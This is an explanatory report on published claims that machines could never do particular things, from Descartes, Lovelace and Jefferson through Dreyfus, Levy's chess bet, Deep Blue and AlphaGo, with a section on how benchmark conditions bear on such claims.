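# Published claims that machines cannot do some specific thing, and how they fared

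## What counts as a claim that machines cannot do something, and when has it failed?

Since the seventeenth century, philosophers, scientists, critics and officials have published claims that machines cannot do some particular thing, such as hold a conversation, play good chess, translate a text or prove a new theorem. Machines have since done many of these things but not others, and a few of the claims could not be tested by any machine's performance. To judge a claim, we need to know what its author meant to rule out, and the short form people usually quote, "computers cannot do X", leaves most of that unclear.

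### The parts of a claim

A claim that machines cannot do something has four parts: the task, the scope, the strength and the ground. The scope is the range of machines the claim covers, which may be one program, every program built by a certain method, or any machine at all. The strength ranges from "not yet" to "never". The ground is the author's reason, which may be past failures, an ingredient that machines lack, a mathematical theorem, or a definition of the task that excludes machines.

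Some authors state all four clearly. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the task is matching human general intelligence, the scope is any machine, the strength is "never", and the ground is that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system one would have to model. Most claims leave some of the four unstated. If a critic wrote in 1985 that "computers cannot write a sonnet", she might have meant any of four things, and a sonnet written by a chatbot in 2026 would bear on them differently.

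| Reading | The claim in full | After the chatbot's sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| This program | The verse program on sale this year cannot write a sonnet | Still true of that program |
| This method | Programs that fill in templates cannot write a sonnet | Untouched, because the chatbot does not fill in templates |
| Not within ten years | No computer will write a sonnet before 1995 | Untouched, because the date passed long ago |
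| Never | No computer will ever write a sonnet | Refuted |

If a new template program had written fourteen passable rhymed lines in 1990, that would have refuted every reading except the one about the program on sale in 1985. The sentence alone fits all four readings, partly because "cannot" is in the present tense, so a reader may take it as a statement about 1985 or as a law of nature.

One program's failure at a task does not show that machines cannot do it. The website Artefacts of Writing (2023) published the replies of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to questions that the mathematician Alan Turing had imagined putting to a machine in 1950. One question was a chess position in which a king and rook can mate a lone king in one move, and ChatGPT named a move that does not give mate. This was good evidence about ChatGPT in 2023, but Winter's *Chess and Computers* describes a machine by the Spanish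 engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo that mated with king and rook and went on show in Paris in 1914.

### Fallen, standing, untestable

A claim has *fallen* when a machine has done the thing as the claim described it. It is *standing* when no machine has, and *untestable* when no observation could settle it.

This report judges a statement of impossibility as a kind of forecast, as does *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). That paper compares such statements to the law of conservation of energy, which amounts to a forecast that every perpetual-motion machine will fail. Believing a forecast changes what a person expects to see, so events cannot confirm or refute a claim that changes nobody's expectations about what machines will do.

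In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". In the wording given by the publisher O'Reilly, he added that the machine must know it had written the poem, and that merely signalling a feeling, "an easy contrivance", would not count. This rules out the only evidence that someone reading the poem or questioning the machine could collect. The claim that a machine cannot produce a sonnet has failed, but Jefferson's condition concerns the thoughts and feelings behind the sonnet, so nothing the machine writes can test it.

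Some academic arguments appear to claim that machines cannot do something but don't identify a task that machines will fail at. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that artificial intelligence was impossible because Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Armstrong and his co-authors observe that this conclusion sounds very strong but puts no limit on what intelligent machines can do. More recently, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) accepts the argument if "meaning" is the relation between words and a world outside language. But he points out that it does not predict how well such a system will translate or do any other task that takes place wholly in text, although several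 later papers cited it as if it did.

One can often make such an argument testable by asking what its author expected to see, but the restatement may be unfair. Armstrong and his co-authors recall the opening advice of Schopenhauer's satirical manual on winning arguments, which is to stretch your opponent's claim and shrink your own. An enthusiast can make a claim easier to refute by turning "template programs cannot" into "no machine can". A sceptic who wrote "never" may say thirty years later that he meant only the programs of his day. People also misremember their own predictions as having been right. The verdict should therefore rest on the published words, not the author's later explanations.

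### What happens when a claim has a date

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, won a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh against John McCarthy, a professor of artificial intelligence at Stanford. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. Levy won the bet, beating Chess 4.7, the leading program of the time, by 4½ to 1½ in 1978. According to a talk by Levy excerpted in *Man versus Chess Machine* (Vishaal, 2010), he won a second, five-year bet in 1984, then lost 0–4 to a program called Deep Thought at the end of 1989.

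Levy's 1968 claim survived that defeat in 1989, because he had said only that no program would beat him within ten years. The defeat did disprove a broader idea that many people might have taken from his victory, that no program would ever beat him in a match. Levy went some way towards that idea himself. In 1973 he correctly wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He also speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Levy's reason throughout was a lack of conceptual progress over two decades, which led him to accurate predictions over ten or twenty years but wrong ones over thirty.

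Kasparov set no date when he told an interviewer in 1989, in Winter's translation, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" In the same answer he asked whether anyone could see a machine writing a novel or poetry. An undated claim can be proved wrong, as his claim about chess was eight years later, but no number of years without a defeat can prove it right. A sceptic who wants to be proved right has to name a date, as Levy did.

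Some authors attach a condition to their claim. Winter quotes a 1963 book in which I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected humans to keep the world championship "for centuries to come", in the absence of "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Deep Blue, a specialised chess computer, was arguably such a machine. On a strict reading, Horowitz and Rothenberg made no prediction about a world with such a machine, so the 1997 match did not refute them, though they seem to have shown little foresight.

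The date also matters when judging claims that machines can do something. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached parity with human translators rested on a flawed experiment. The same claim looks much more reasonable in 2025, the paper adds, but it was still wrong in 2018.

### Rules, networks and tests

Most of the programs early critics had in mind followed rules that people wrote. The programmers of a chess program typically specified how the pieces move, how far ahead to look and how much a rook is worth. For such a program to write verse, somebody would have to write down rhyme lists, grammar and some notion of what makes a line good. A neural network is instead a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output, and nobody writes its rules. Engineers feed it an example, measure how far its output is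 from the right one, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A critic who says that computers cannot write poetry because no one can state the rules of good poetry may be right about the older programs, but the argument does not apply to a network that learns from poems.

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. Frontier models are the most capable models publicly available at a given date. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Many recent claims that machines cannot do something rest on a low benchmark score.

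A low score is mainly evidence about the model that got it. Bowman gives the example of BERT, a 2018 language model that scored slightly worse than chance on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested in nearly the same way, scored 96%. Anyone who tested only BERT and wrote that language models cannot solve these puzzles was claiming more than the test showed.

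The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, thinking time and repeated tries. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 work far longer than testers usually allow, and counted the work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

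Raising the token limit from one million to ten million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to five million added an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The average gain on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, was 0.3 points. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains differed widely between models. A run counted as a success if any of the model's submitted answers was right, and in half of the runs the testers told the model after each attempt whether it had succeeded. This feedback nearly doubled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5.

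Even the smaller gain is enough to disprove a careless claim that a model "cannot" do something. A failure under a tight limit shows only that the model did not solve the problem in the time allowed. Claiming more requires a reason to think that extra time, better tools or another attempt would not have helped. For HealthBench there is some reason to think so, since a vastly larger budget hardly changed the result, though the same study found that letting models revise their answers raised scores.

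A high score can also mislead. If the test questions or their answers were in the model's training text, a problem called contamination, the model may be recalling an answer it could not have worked out, and a claim can appear to have failed when it has not. Whether a claim has failed also depends on how often a model has to succeed. One genuine success is enough to refute "no machine can do this" but is very weak evidence against "no machine can do this reliably". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present in a model, and notes that researchers usually settle disputes between such claims informally.

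### Why a list of famous failures is not a sample

Lists of mistaken predictions about machines are easy to find, and what they seem to prove depends on who compiled them. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* opens with Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who wrote in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until a computer beat Kasparov in 1997. A list of sceptics' mistakes could open with Kasparov's "never", which the same match proved wrong. A reader who saw only one of the lists would conclude that enthusiasts always promise too much, or that sceptics are always wrong.

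People quote a prediction when its failure is funny, so a list of famous "cannot" claims can overstate how often such claims fail. Someone who said in 1975 that no computer would drive a taxi across London by 1985 was right, but nobody has any reason to repeat it. Even a modest difference in how often people repeat right and wrong claims can hide the real proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 "cannot" claims turn out wrong, and that half of the wrong ones but only one in a hundred of the right ones become well known. Then 50 of the 59 famous claims are wrong, and a failure rate of 10% looks like 85%. A list of famous quotations doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth. Levy's bet is an exception, a correct "cannot" claim that people still retell, probably because of the party, the professor and the money.

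A claim can also lose parts when it is quoted. Mortimer Taube, an American pioneer of information retrieval, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". The line has appeared among examples of scientists' baseless pessimism, where it looks like a wrong prediction of how strong chess programs would become. But for Taube, playing a game included seeing the board and enjoying the game, and he did not deny that a machine might choose good moves. He may be wrong about what playing is, but his claim is untestable, and anyone who lists it as failed has substituted a different task.

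## What did thinkers from Descartes to Turing's critics say machines could never do?

Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, traces the argument over thinking machines to the seventeenth century, when René Descartes and Blaise Pascal denied that a machine could think and Thomas Hobbes held that thought was itself mechanical. Only Descartes made a claim that can be checked, because he wrote down what a machine would fail to do.

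### Descartes's two tests

Descartes proposed the tests in the fifth part of *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He had just explained the bodies of animals as machines, and he thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and shape of an ape from a real ape. But he argued that there were two ways to tell a machine in human shape from a real person.

First, Descartes said, a machine could never arrange words "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence". The French of the *Discours de la méthode* is a little stronger, since it requires a reply to the sense of "tout ce qui se dira", everything that anyone will say. Descartes accepted that a machine might utter words, and even cry out in pain if someone touched it in the right place. He thought even "men of the lowest grade of intellect" could meet his standard.

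Second, Descartes argued that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. It was therefore "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough parts for "all the occurrences of life". The phrase then meant impossible for all practical purposes, so his argument fell short of a proof.

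The first claim stood for about 385 years. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, seemed to some people to refute it. ELIZA played a psychotherapist. Grabiner explains that the word "mother" triggered a request to hear more about the family, and that when nothing in the script fitted, the program went back to something the patient had earlier called "my". Descartes had already allowed for a machine that responds this way, though to touch rather than typed words. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, differs because it replies to the point on subjects nobody prepared it for. It makes mistakes, such as the false checkmate it offered in 2023, but so do the dullest people, and a wrong answer can still be relevant to the question.

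Descartes thought the ability to converse was a sure sign of reason. Now that machines can converse, one must either credit them with reason or stop treating conversation as proof of it. The philosopher John Searle had already rejected that proof in 1980, with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so thorough that his written replies pass for a fluent speaker's. Searle concluded that a machine could pass such a test and understand nothing, which preserves Descartes's conclusion about machines but abandons his argument for it.

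Descartes's second claim, that no single machine could manage the whole of ordinary life, has not been refuted in 389 years. It is harder to refute than his first because success at any one task doesn't disprove it; Descartes himself pointed out that a clock keeps time better than we do. No machine yet copes with an unfamiliar kitchen or a crying child as well as it copes with conversation. But his reason for the claim was wrong. He assumed that a machine needs new parts for each new action, whereas a programmable computer can keep the same parts and change its instructions.

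### Lovelace's one engine

Ada Lovelace explained that difference in 1843 by comparing two calculating machines by the English inventor Charles Babbage. The Difference Engine could only add, in one fixed sequence. The Analytical Engine, which Babbage designed but never finished, would follow instructions on punched cards, as a Jacquard loom does, so it could carry out any calculation whose steps someone could set out.

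In Note G of her *Notes by the Translator*, attached to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", but it had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths". Her claim was about this one engine, and she made it in the present tense, without saying "never". She based it on the engine's design, in which people work out the steps and supply them on cards. She was trying to restrain exaggerated hopes, and in the same note she warned that people who find they have overrated a new thing tend to undervalue it next.

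Lovelace wrote in Note A that if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form the engine could handle, it might compose music "of any degree of complexity or extent". She evidently thought a machine could compose by rules that people supply without originating anything.

Lovelace's claim that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything still stands for that machine, because nobody ever ran it. But Turing pointed out that the engine was a universal computer, one that can imitate any other digital computer if it has enough storage and speed. If any digital computer can originate something, then in principle Babbage's could too, though not with the storage he planned.

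The broader claim, that no computer can originate anything, owes much to the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree. Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* describes how Hartree, annoyed by newspaper talk of "electronic brains", cited Lovelace in 1949 to support his view that designers and operators have to do all the thinking beforehand. Hartree added that equipment capable of learning might still be possible, but that the machines built or planned so far did not seem to have that property. Turing had already addressed the claim in a lecture in February 1947. He granted that people had so far given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail, asked whether this always had to be so, and said he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience".

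Neural networks have since supported Turing's view, because engineers specify how a network is trained but not the rules it learns. In a later essay in The American Scholar, the critic Mark Halpern still defends Lovelace. He argues that she plainly meant the computer does *only* what we know how to order, and that this remains true because every program consists of instructions for operating on bits. He is probably right about what she meant. But if running any program counts as obeying an order, no output could refute the claim, so it can't be used to predict what computers will produce.

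In a discussion with Turing and others in October 1949, the Manchester mathematician Max Newman said that the dispute rested on a belief that machines can do nothing "radically new", and that people should work on it by experiment, according to the notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. He suggested asking whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper.

BACON, a family of programs from the 1980s, was an early attempt at something similar in science. Given experimental data, the programs found several laws, and in one case introduced a new quantity, which we call specific heat, to make the numbers fit. This is weak evidence against the broad claim, because the laws were already known and the programmers had chosen which quantities to supply. Later claims about originality were more specific, and some are easier to check.

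### Jefferson's sonnet

In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet or concerto from felt emotion, not by a "chance fall of symbols", and know that it had written it.

Machines could write out verse long before Jefferson made his demand. Crosthwaite (2011), in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, describes clockwork figures from the decades around 1800 that wrote short poems with a quill. One by Henri Maillardet reached a Philadelphia museum in pieces in 1928 and wrote out three poems after an engineer repaired it. People had composed those poems and built them into the mechanism, so Jefferson was right to ask for more than handwriting. Language models now meet this half of his demand by composing sonnets on whatever subject a user chooses.

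Turing thought one could also test whether a machine knew what it had written. In his 1950 paper he imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its own sonnet. Asked why it wrote "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well, it answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Gonçalves argues that this answered both Jefferson's demand and Descartes's, since Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture has pencil marks beside both the sonnet passage and the account of Descartes's tests. A language model can handle this kind of examination, so the claim that machines can't know what they have written has failed too, if answering questions is enough to show such knowledge.

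The only remaining requirement is feeling, which no examination can detect. Turing replied that anyone who insists on it must also doubt that other people have minds, since we judge them by their behaviour too. Jefferson could avoid that conclusion because he held that emotion colours thought and that hormones shape both. He could credit other people with feelings because they have bodies like his, and deny them to a machine because it has no glands. He said of a mechanical tortoise that a real one would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". His position is consistent, but it means that the sonnet was not the real test, since a machine without hormones would fail however well it wrote.

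### Turing's list

In the same paper, Turing collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". He did not say who made them, and remarked that people usually offer no support for them. The table uses the plain meaning of each claim.

| No machine can ... | Turing's comment in 1950 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| be kind, or be friendly | Friendship is harder with something that cannot share our pleasures | Fallen for conduct, untestable for feeling |
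| be resourceful | None | Fallen: programs try another method when one fails |
| be beautiful | The machines people have seen are ugly | Fallen before he wrote, if the clockwork writers count |
| have initiative | None | Fallen for choosing steps towards a goal, untestable if the goal must be truly its own |
| have a sense of humour | None | Fallen for making and explaining jokes, untestable for being amused |
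| tell right from wrong | None | Fallen for judging ordinary cases, untestable if it takes a conscience |
| make mistakes | Confuses a breakdown with a wrong conclusion, and nothing prevents the second | Fallen: it was false from the start |
| fall in love | None | Untestable |
| enjoy strawberries and cream | Perhaps possible, but trying would be "idiotic" | Untestable |
| make someone fall in love with it | None | Fallen: people have fallen in love with chatbots |
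| learn from experience | Possible, and the best route to machine intelligence | Fallen: neural networks learn from examples |
| use words properly | None | Fallen for usage, untestable if it takes an inner grasp of meaning |
| be the subject of its own thought | A machine could help to write its own programs | Fallen in Turing's sense, untestable if it takes awareness |
| behave as variously as a person | Another way of saying that it has little storage | Standing, like Descartes's second claim |
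| do something really new | Machines often surprised him | Fallen: programs have proved theorems that nobody had proved |

Like Jefferson's demand, seven of the sixteen abilities combine something a machine can be seen to do with something it would have to feel or be aware of. Turing wrote that such claims are often the argument from consciousness in disguise. For example, *Can machines think*, an early reply to him, argues that if a machine said "I enjoy strawberries and cream", we would not take the words as we take a person's, and might suppose there was "a gramophone record inside". Asking a few new questions would rule out the gramophone record but would not settle whether the machine enjoyed anything.

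### Do people generalise from the machines they have seen?

Turing thought people arrived at the list by generalizing from the machines they had seen. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, each built for one purpose and useless for any other, concludes that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He thought many of the limits came from small storage, and noted that until recently a machine that could hold even a thousand digits had been very rare.

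This fits Descartes's second test well. He knew clocks and automata, in which each movement needs its own mechanism, and he assumed that this was true of all machines. That part of his argument failed, but he also had a separate reason, his belief that the rational soul could not arise from matter.

Turing's diagnosis does not fit Lovelace. The engine she described did not exist, so she worked from its design, and she spent much of her first note explaining why nobody should judge it by earlier calculating machines. The diagnosis better fits some of the people who quoted her, because they took her remark about one design as a rule for all computers.

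Jefferson is a harder case because he knew about the new computers and did not argue that they were too simple. If he generalised, it was from living things, since every creature he knew to have feelings also had glands and nerves. That is also induction, but seeing more machines of the usual kind would not correct it, because they all lack glands.

The diagnosis also leaves out what these writers feared. Jefferson told the surgeons that the idea of thinking like machines "erodes religious beliefs", and Descartes wrote that few errors did more to lead weak minds away from virtue than the belief that animals have souls like ours. Such fears do not make a claim false, and a generalisation from limited experience of machines can still be correct.

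Turing foresaw machines more capable than those of his day, but he expected them too soon. In November 1946, Gonçalves reports, he told the *Daily Telegraph* that "possibly in 30 years" it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man. That would have been 1976, about 46 years before ChatGPT. A sceptic who had bet against that forecast, as David Levy bet against John McCarthy's about chess, would have won.

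## What happened to the claims about chess and Go?

Claims about chess and Go are easier to judge than claims about kindness or originality, because the result of a game is clear. People were already arguing about a chess-playing machine more than a century before anyone wrote a program that could play a full game.

### The chess-playing Turk

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel showed paying audiences in American cities a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, which he presented as a chess-playing machine. Wolfgang von Kempelen had built it in Vienna around 1770, and it usually won. Edgar Allan Poe concluded in his essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836) that a man was hiding inside. He was right. A succession of strong players had operated the figure from inside its cabinet.

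Poe's best evidence that a person operated the Turk was that nobody ever saw Maelzel's assistant, Schlumberger, while it was playing, and that the performances stopped when he fell ill during a visit to Richmond. His argument about what machines could do was weaker. He wrote that a calculating machine like Babbage's is possible because each step in arithmetic follows from the one before, but that no move in chess follows necessarily from the last. That shows only that nobody can plan a whole game in advance. A machine just needs a rule for answering each move, and by 1914 Torres y Quevedo's machine had one for endings with king and rook.

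Poe also argued that the Turk was not a pure machine because it sometimes lost, and a pure machine would always win. He assumed that once an inventor could make a machine play chess, making it win every game would be no harder. The first chess programmers found that it was harder.

### Simon's forecast and Dreyfus's four areas

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that played legal but weak chess on a six-by-six board, and a year later Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM computer played on a full board. These were the state of the art when Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Simon was then developing his own chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

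Some sceptics of the time did not really dispute the forecast. Mortimer Taube's remark about chess and football, for instance, was about what counts as playing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did make claims about what programs would achieve, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He compared the predictions of Simon and others with their results, and found that in game playing, problem solving and translation, quick early success on easy cases was followed by bold forecasts and then a stall.

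Dreyfus explained the pattern by dividing intelligent activity into four areas. He argued that researchers had succeeded in two and wrongly assumed that the other two were the same kind of problem.

| Area | Examples | Games | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Good |
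| Simple formal: explicit rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Simple logic proofs, reading a typed page | Nim, noughts and crosses, checkers | Good |
| Complex formal: explicit rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Planning, harder mathematics | Chess, Go | Slight |
| Non-formal: no explicit rules | Everyday language, recognising distorted patterns | Riddles | None |

Chess is in the third group because the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering some 729 million sequences. In checkers, with about seven legal moves, it means about 118,000. A chess program therefore has to ignore most moves, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which ones to consider. Dreyfus objected that any such rule would sometimes discard the winning move.

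Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem because they do not begin by searching. He quoted a player thinking aloud for one of Simon's studies, who said "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook" before starting to work through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus doubted that this player had checked every piece in turn, even unconsciously. He proposed that the whole board affects a player from the edge of attention, much as we can hear a clock without noticing it until it stops ticking, and makes certain areas look promising or dangerous. He called this "fringe consciousness" and held that digital computers lacked it.

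He also argued that a program needs a definition of "danger" to judge a position. But whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose a check, and who is ahead, and some of these depend in turn on which other pieces are in danger. If the programmer stops following these dependencies early, the program plays crudely. If the programmer keeps following them, the definition becomes circular. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the move requires.

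### Mac Hack and Papert's rebuttal

In 1967 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by his MIT colleague Richard Greenblatt. The program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, and its only comment was a phrase from the 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day, not making a prediction.

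In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) told this story with open delight and then attacked Dreyfus's reasoning. The paper is at least as rude as the one it answers, but several of its arguments are good. Dreyfus had classed checkers as a simple game partly because he believed a program could examine every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. With seven legal moves a turn, that is about 80,000 trillion sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Neither checkers nor chess could be calculated out in full, so the games differed only in degree.

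If the difference is one of degree, the size of the computer matters, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never considered it. Even if the early programs had failed because the task was beyond their machines, he wrote, one could still ask whether a computer with "a thousand or a million times ..." would do better. He also suspected that bugs explained much of the bad play, since the early programs had played so few games that their programmers could hardly have found them all.

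Papert then asked whether Mac Hack was one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had said digital computers could not deliver. If it was, Dreyfus's method had already misled him once. Dreyfus could instead discount the program because it was not a world champion and did not think like a person, but then he would no longer be denying that machines could reach ordinary human competence, and he would have no reason to call researchers deluded for expecting it.

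Dreyfus replied in a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), where he partly retreated on checkers without saying so. In the book's classification, the simple games are nim and noughts and crosses. He now cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as a partial success in the same area as chess, and wrote that how far heuristics could go there was "an empirical question".

Papert was also too optimistic. Dreyfus quotes him telling a RAND meeting in November 1966, a year before Simon's deadline, that the championship forecast was reasonable as a statement of a possible near-term goal. A computer did not beat the world champion until thirty years after that deadline.

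### What Dreyfus said could not be done

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* had Dreyfus saying that no computer would ever play even amateur chess, and he was right to object. His 1965 sentence about "even amateur chess" reported what programs had not done and made no prediction. It begins with "Still" and ends by remarking that the world championship is only two years away, a joke about Simon's forecast. The report was slightly harsh, because Dreyfus himself quoted a description of Bernstein's two games as "passable amateur" play.

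Elsewhere in the paper, he did write in the summary that significant developments in the two harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing example was the human brain. Chess and Go are in one of those areas. In the body of the paper, he wrote that digital computers could handle that area only "to a small extent" and were near the limit of what they could do.

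He hedged these statements in places. He conceded that a computer could in principle calculate the whole of chess, and that only experiment would show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics might go. He claimed that digital computers would make no significant progress at chess, arguing that they had stalled and lacked something human players have. He did not claim that chess was impossible for all machines, or even logically impossible for digital ones.

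That claim turned out to be false. The computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 was digital, as were all the chess programs that improved on Mac Hack before it. When the claim was refuted depends on what counts as significant. In 1972 Dreyfus noted that Mac Hack had lost every tournament game for two years, rated the best computer play as that of a weak club player, and wrote that given the limitations of digital computers "this is just what one would expect". That is hard to reconcile with a defence that he was only reporting the state of the art.

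Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge Dreyfus's 1965 paper astoundingly prescient, and more accurate than the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, in which the field's founders expected rapid progress on language and abstract thought. They argue that, by every ordinary sign, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. They credit Dreyfus with recognizing the cycle of success and disappointment, the difficulty of ambiguous language and the importance of context, but think he went wrong by pushing his conclusions to extremes. They give no weight to his later statement that he had never called the achievements of AI impossible.

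Some also count chess in Dreyfus's favour, because in 1965 decent chess computers were still a long way off. That is generous, since a program beat Dreyfus himself within two years, though none earned a master's title in the United States until 1983. He judged better than Simon how long the work would take. But Papert was right that Dreyfus had not shown any barrier, and his claim that digital computers had nearly reached their limit was false for chess.

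One of Dreyfus's more modest forecasts came true. He suggested in 1965 that a player who found the promising part of the board himself, then had a machine work through the moves, would be a formidable opponent. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both grandmasters used computers. Today's best programs can beat any grandmaster without human help.

### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

David Levy made his bet against John McCarthy in August 1968, nine months after Simon's deadline had passed. Dreyfus's book quotes Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, writing two months later that machines could already play at championship level. Levy's claim, with its ten-year limit, was much better than Michie's, and better than Dreyfus's. McCarthy and Papert, who had joined his side of the bet, lost in 1978, but by a smaller margin than Levy had expected. Levy wrote afterwards that Chess 4.7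 was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968.

A year after Levy collected his money, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He guessed that a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play by saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

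In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue disproved this when it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after an earlier version took a game from Kasparov. Rather than conclude that the machine was thinking, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

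### A hundred years for Go

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the same newspaper ran an article on Go, the East Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, perhaps longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months.

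He had good reason to think Go was harder. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, against 30 or so in chess, so the number of possible sequences grows much faster. It is also harder for a program to judge who is winning. In chess it can get a rough answer by adding up the value of the pieces, but in Go the stones are all alike and a stone's value depends on those around it. For both reasons, the method that had beaten Kasparov did not transfer to Go.

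Programs improved in the following years, mainly by playing out large numbers of semi-random games from a position and counting the wins. Even so, in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs, guessed that beating a top professional without a handicap would take perhaps ten more years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. This was 19 years after Hut's remark. He had worded his claim cautiously, with "may be", but his estimate was about 80 years too long.

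AlphaGo's engineers trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could often predict their moves. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself, and used the results to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the first network picked out a few promising moves, the program searched ahead from those, and the second network helped judge the positions that the search reached.

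Dreyfus said in 1972 that chess programs needed "something which corresponds to the master's way of seeing the board" as having promising and threatening areas. He could not see how a digital computer would do this, because it calculates in separate steps. He was thinking of programs whose heuristics programmers would have to write down. AlphaGo's networks ran on digital computers, but they learned from examples what makes an area of the board promising, which is close to what Dreyfus had described.

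### Did a machine have to play as people do?

Most of the failed claims about chess assumed that the only way to play well is to think as strong players do. The people who knew most about human chess tended to make this assumption. Adriaan de Groot, a chess master and psychologist who had studied how masters choose their moves, wrote in 1964 that he had little hope of substantial improvement in the programs. Another master, Eliot Hearst, thought in 1967 that Mac Hack's tournament results gave no reason to change that opinion. De Groot and Dreyfus described human play fairly well, since masters do consider few positions and do seem to see at once what matters in them. But people need that method because they can examine only a few dozen positions, and a machine that can examine 200 million a second may not need it. Papert had made the general point in 1968 that our impression of how our own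 minds work does not tell us how a machine must work to get the same result.

Simon was an optimist, but he assumed much the same thing. He believed masters played by heuristics, which researchers could discover by recording what players said and where they looked, and then build into a program. His forecast depended on that work going quickly, but it went slowly. The program that finally fulfilled the forecast relied more on fast search than on imitating masters.

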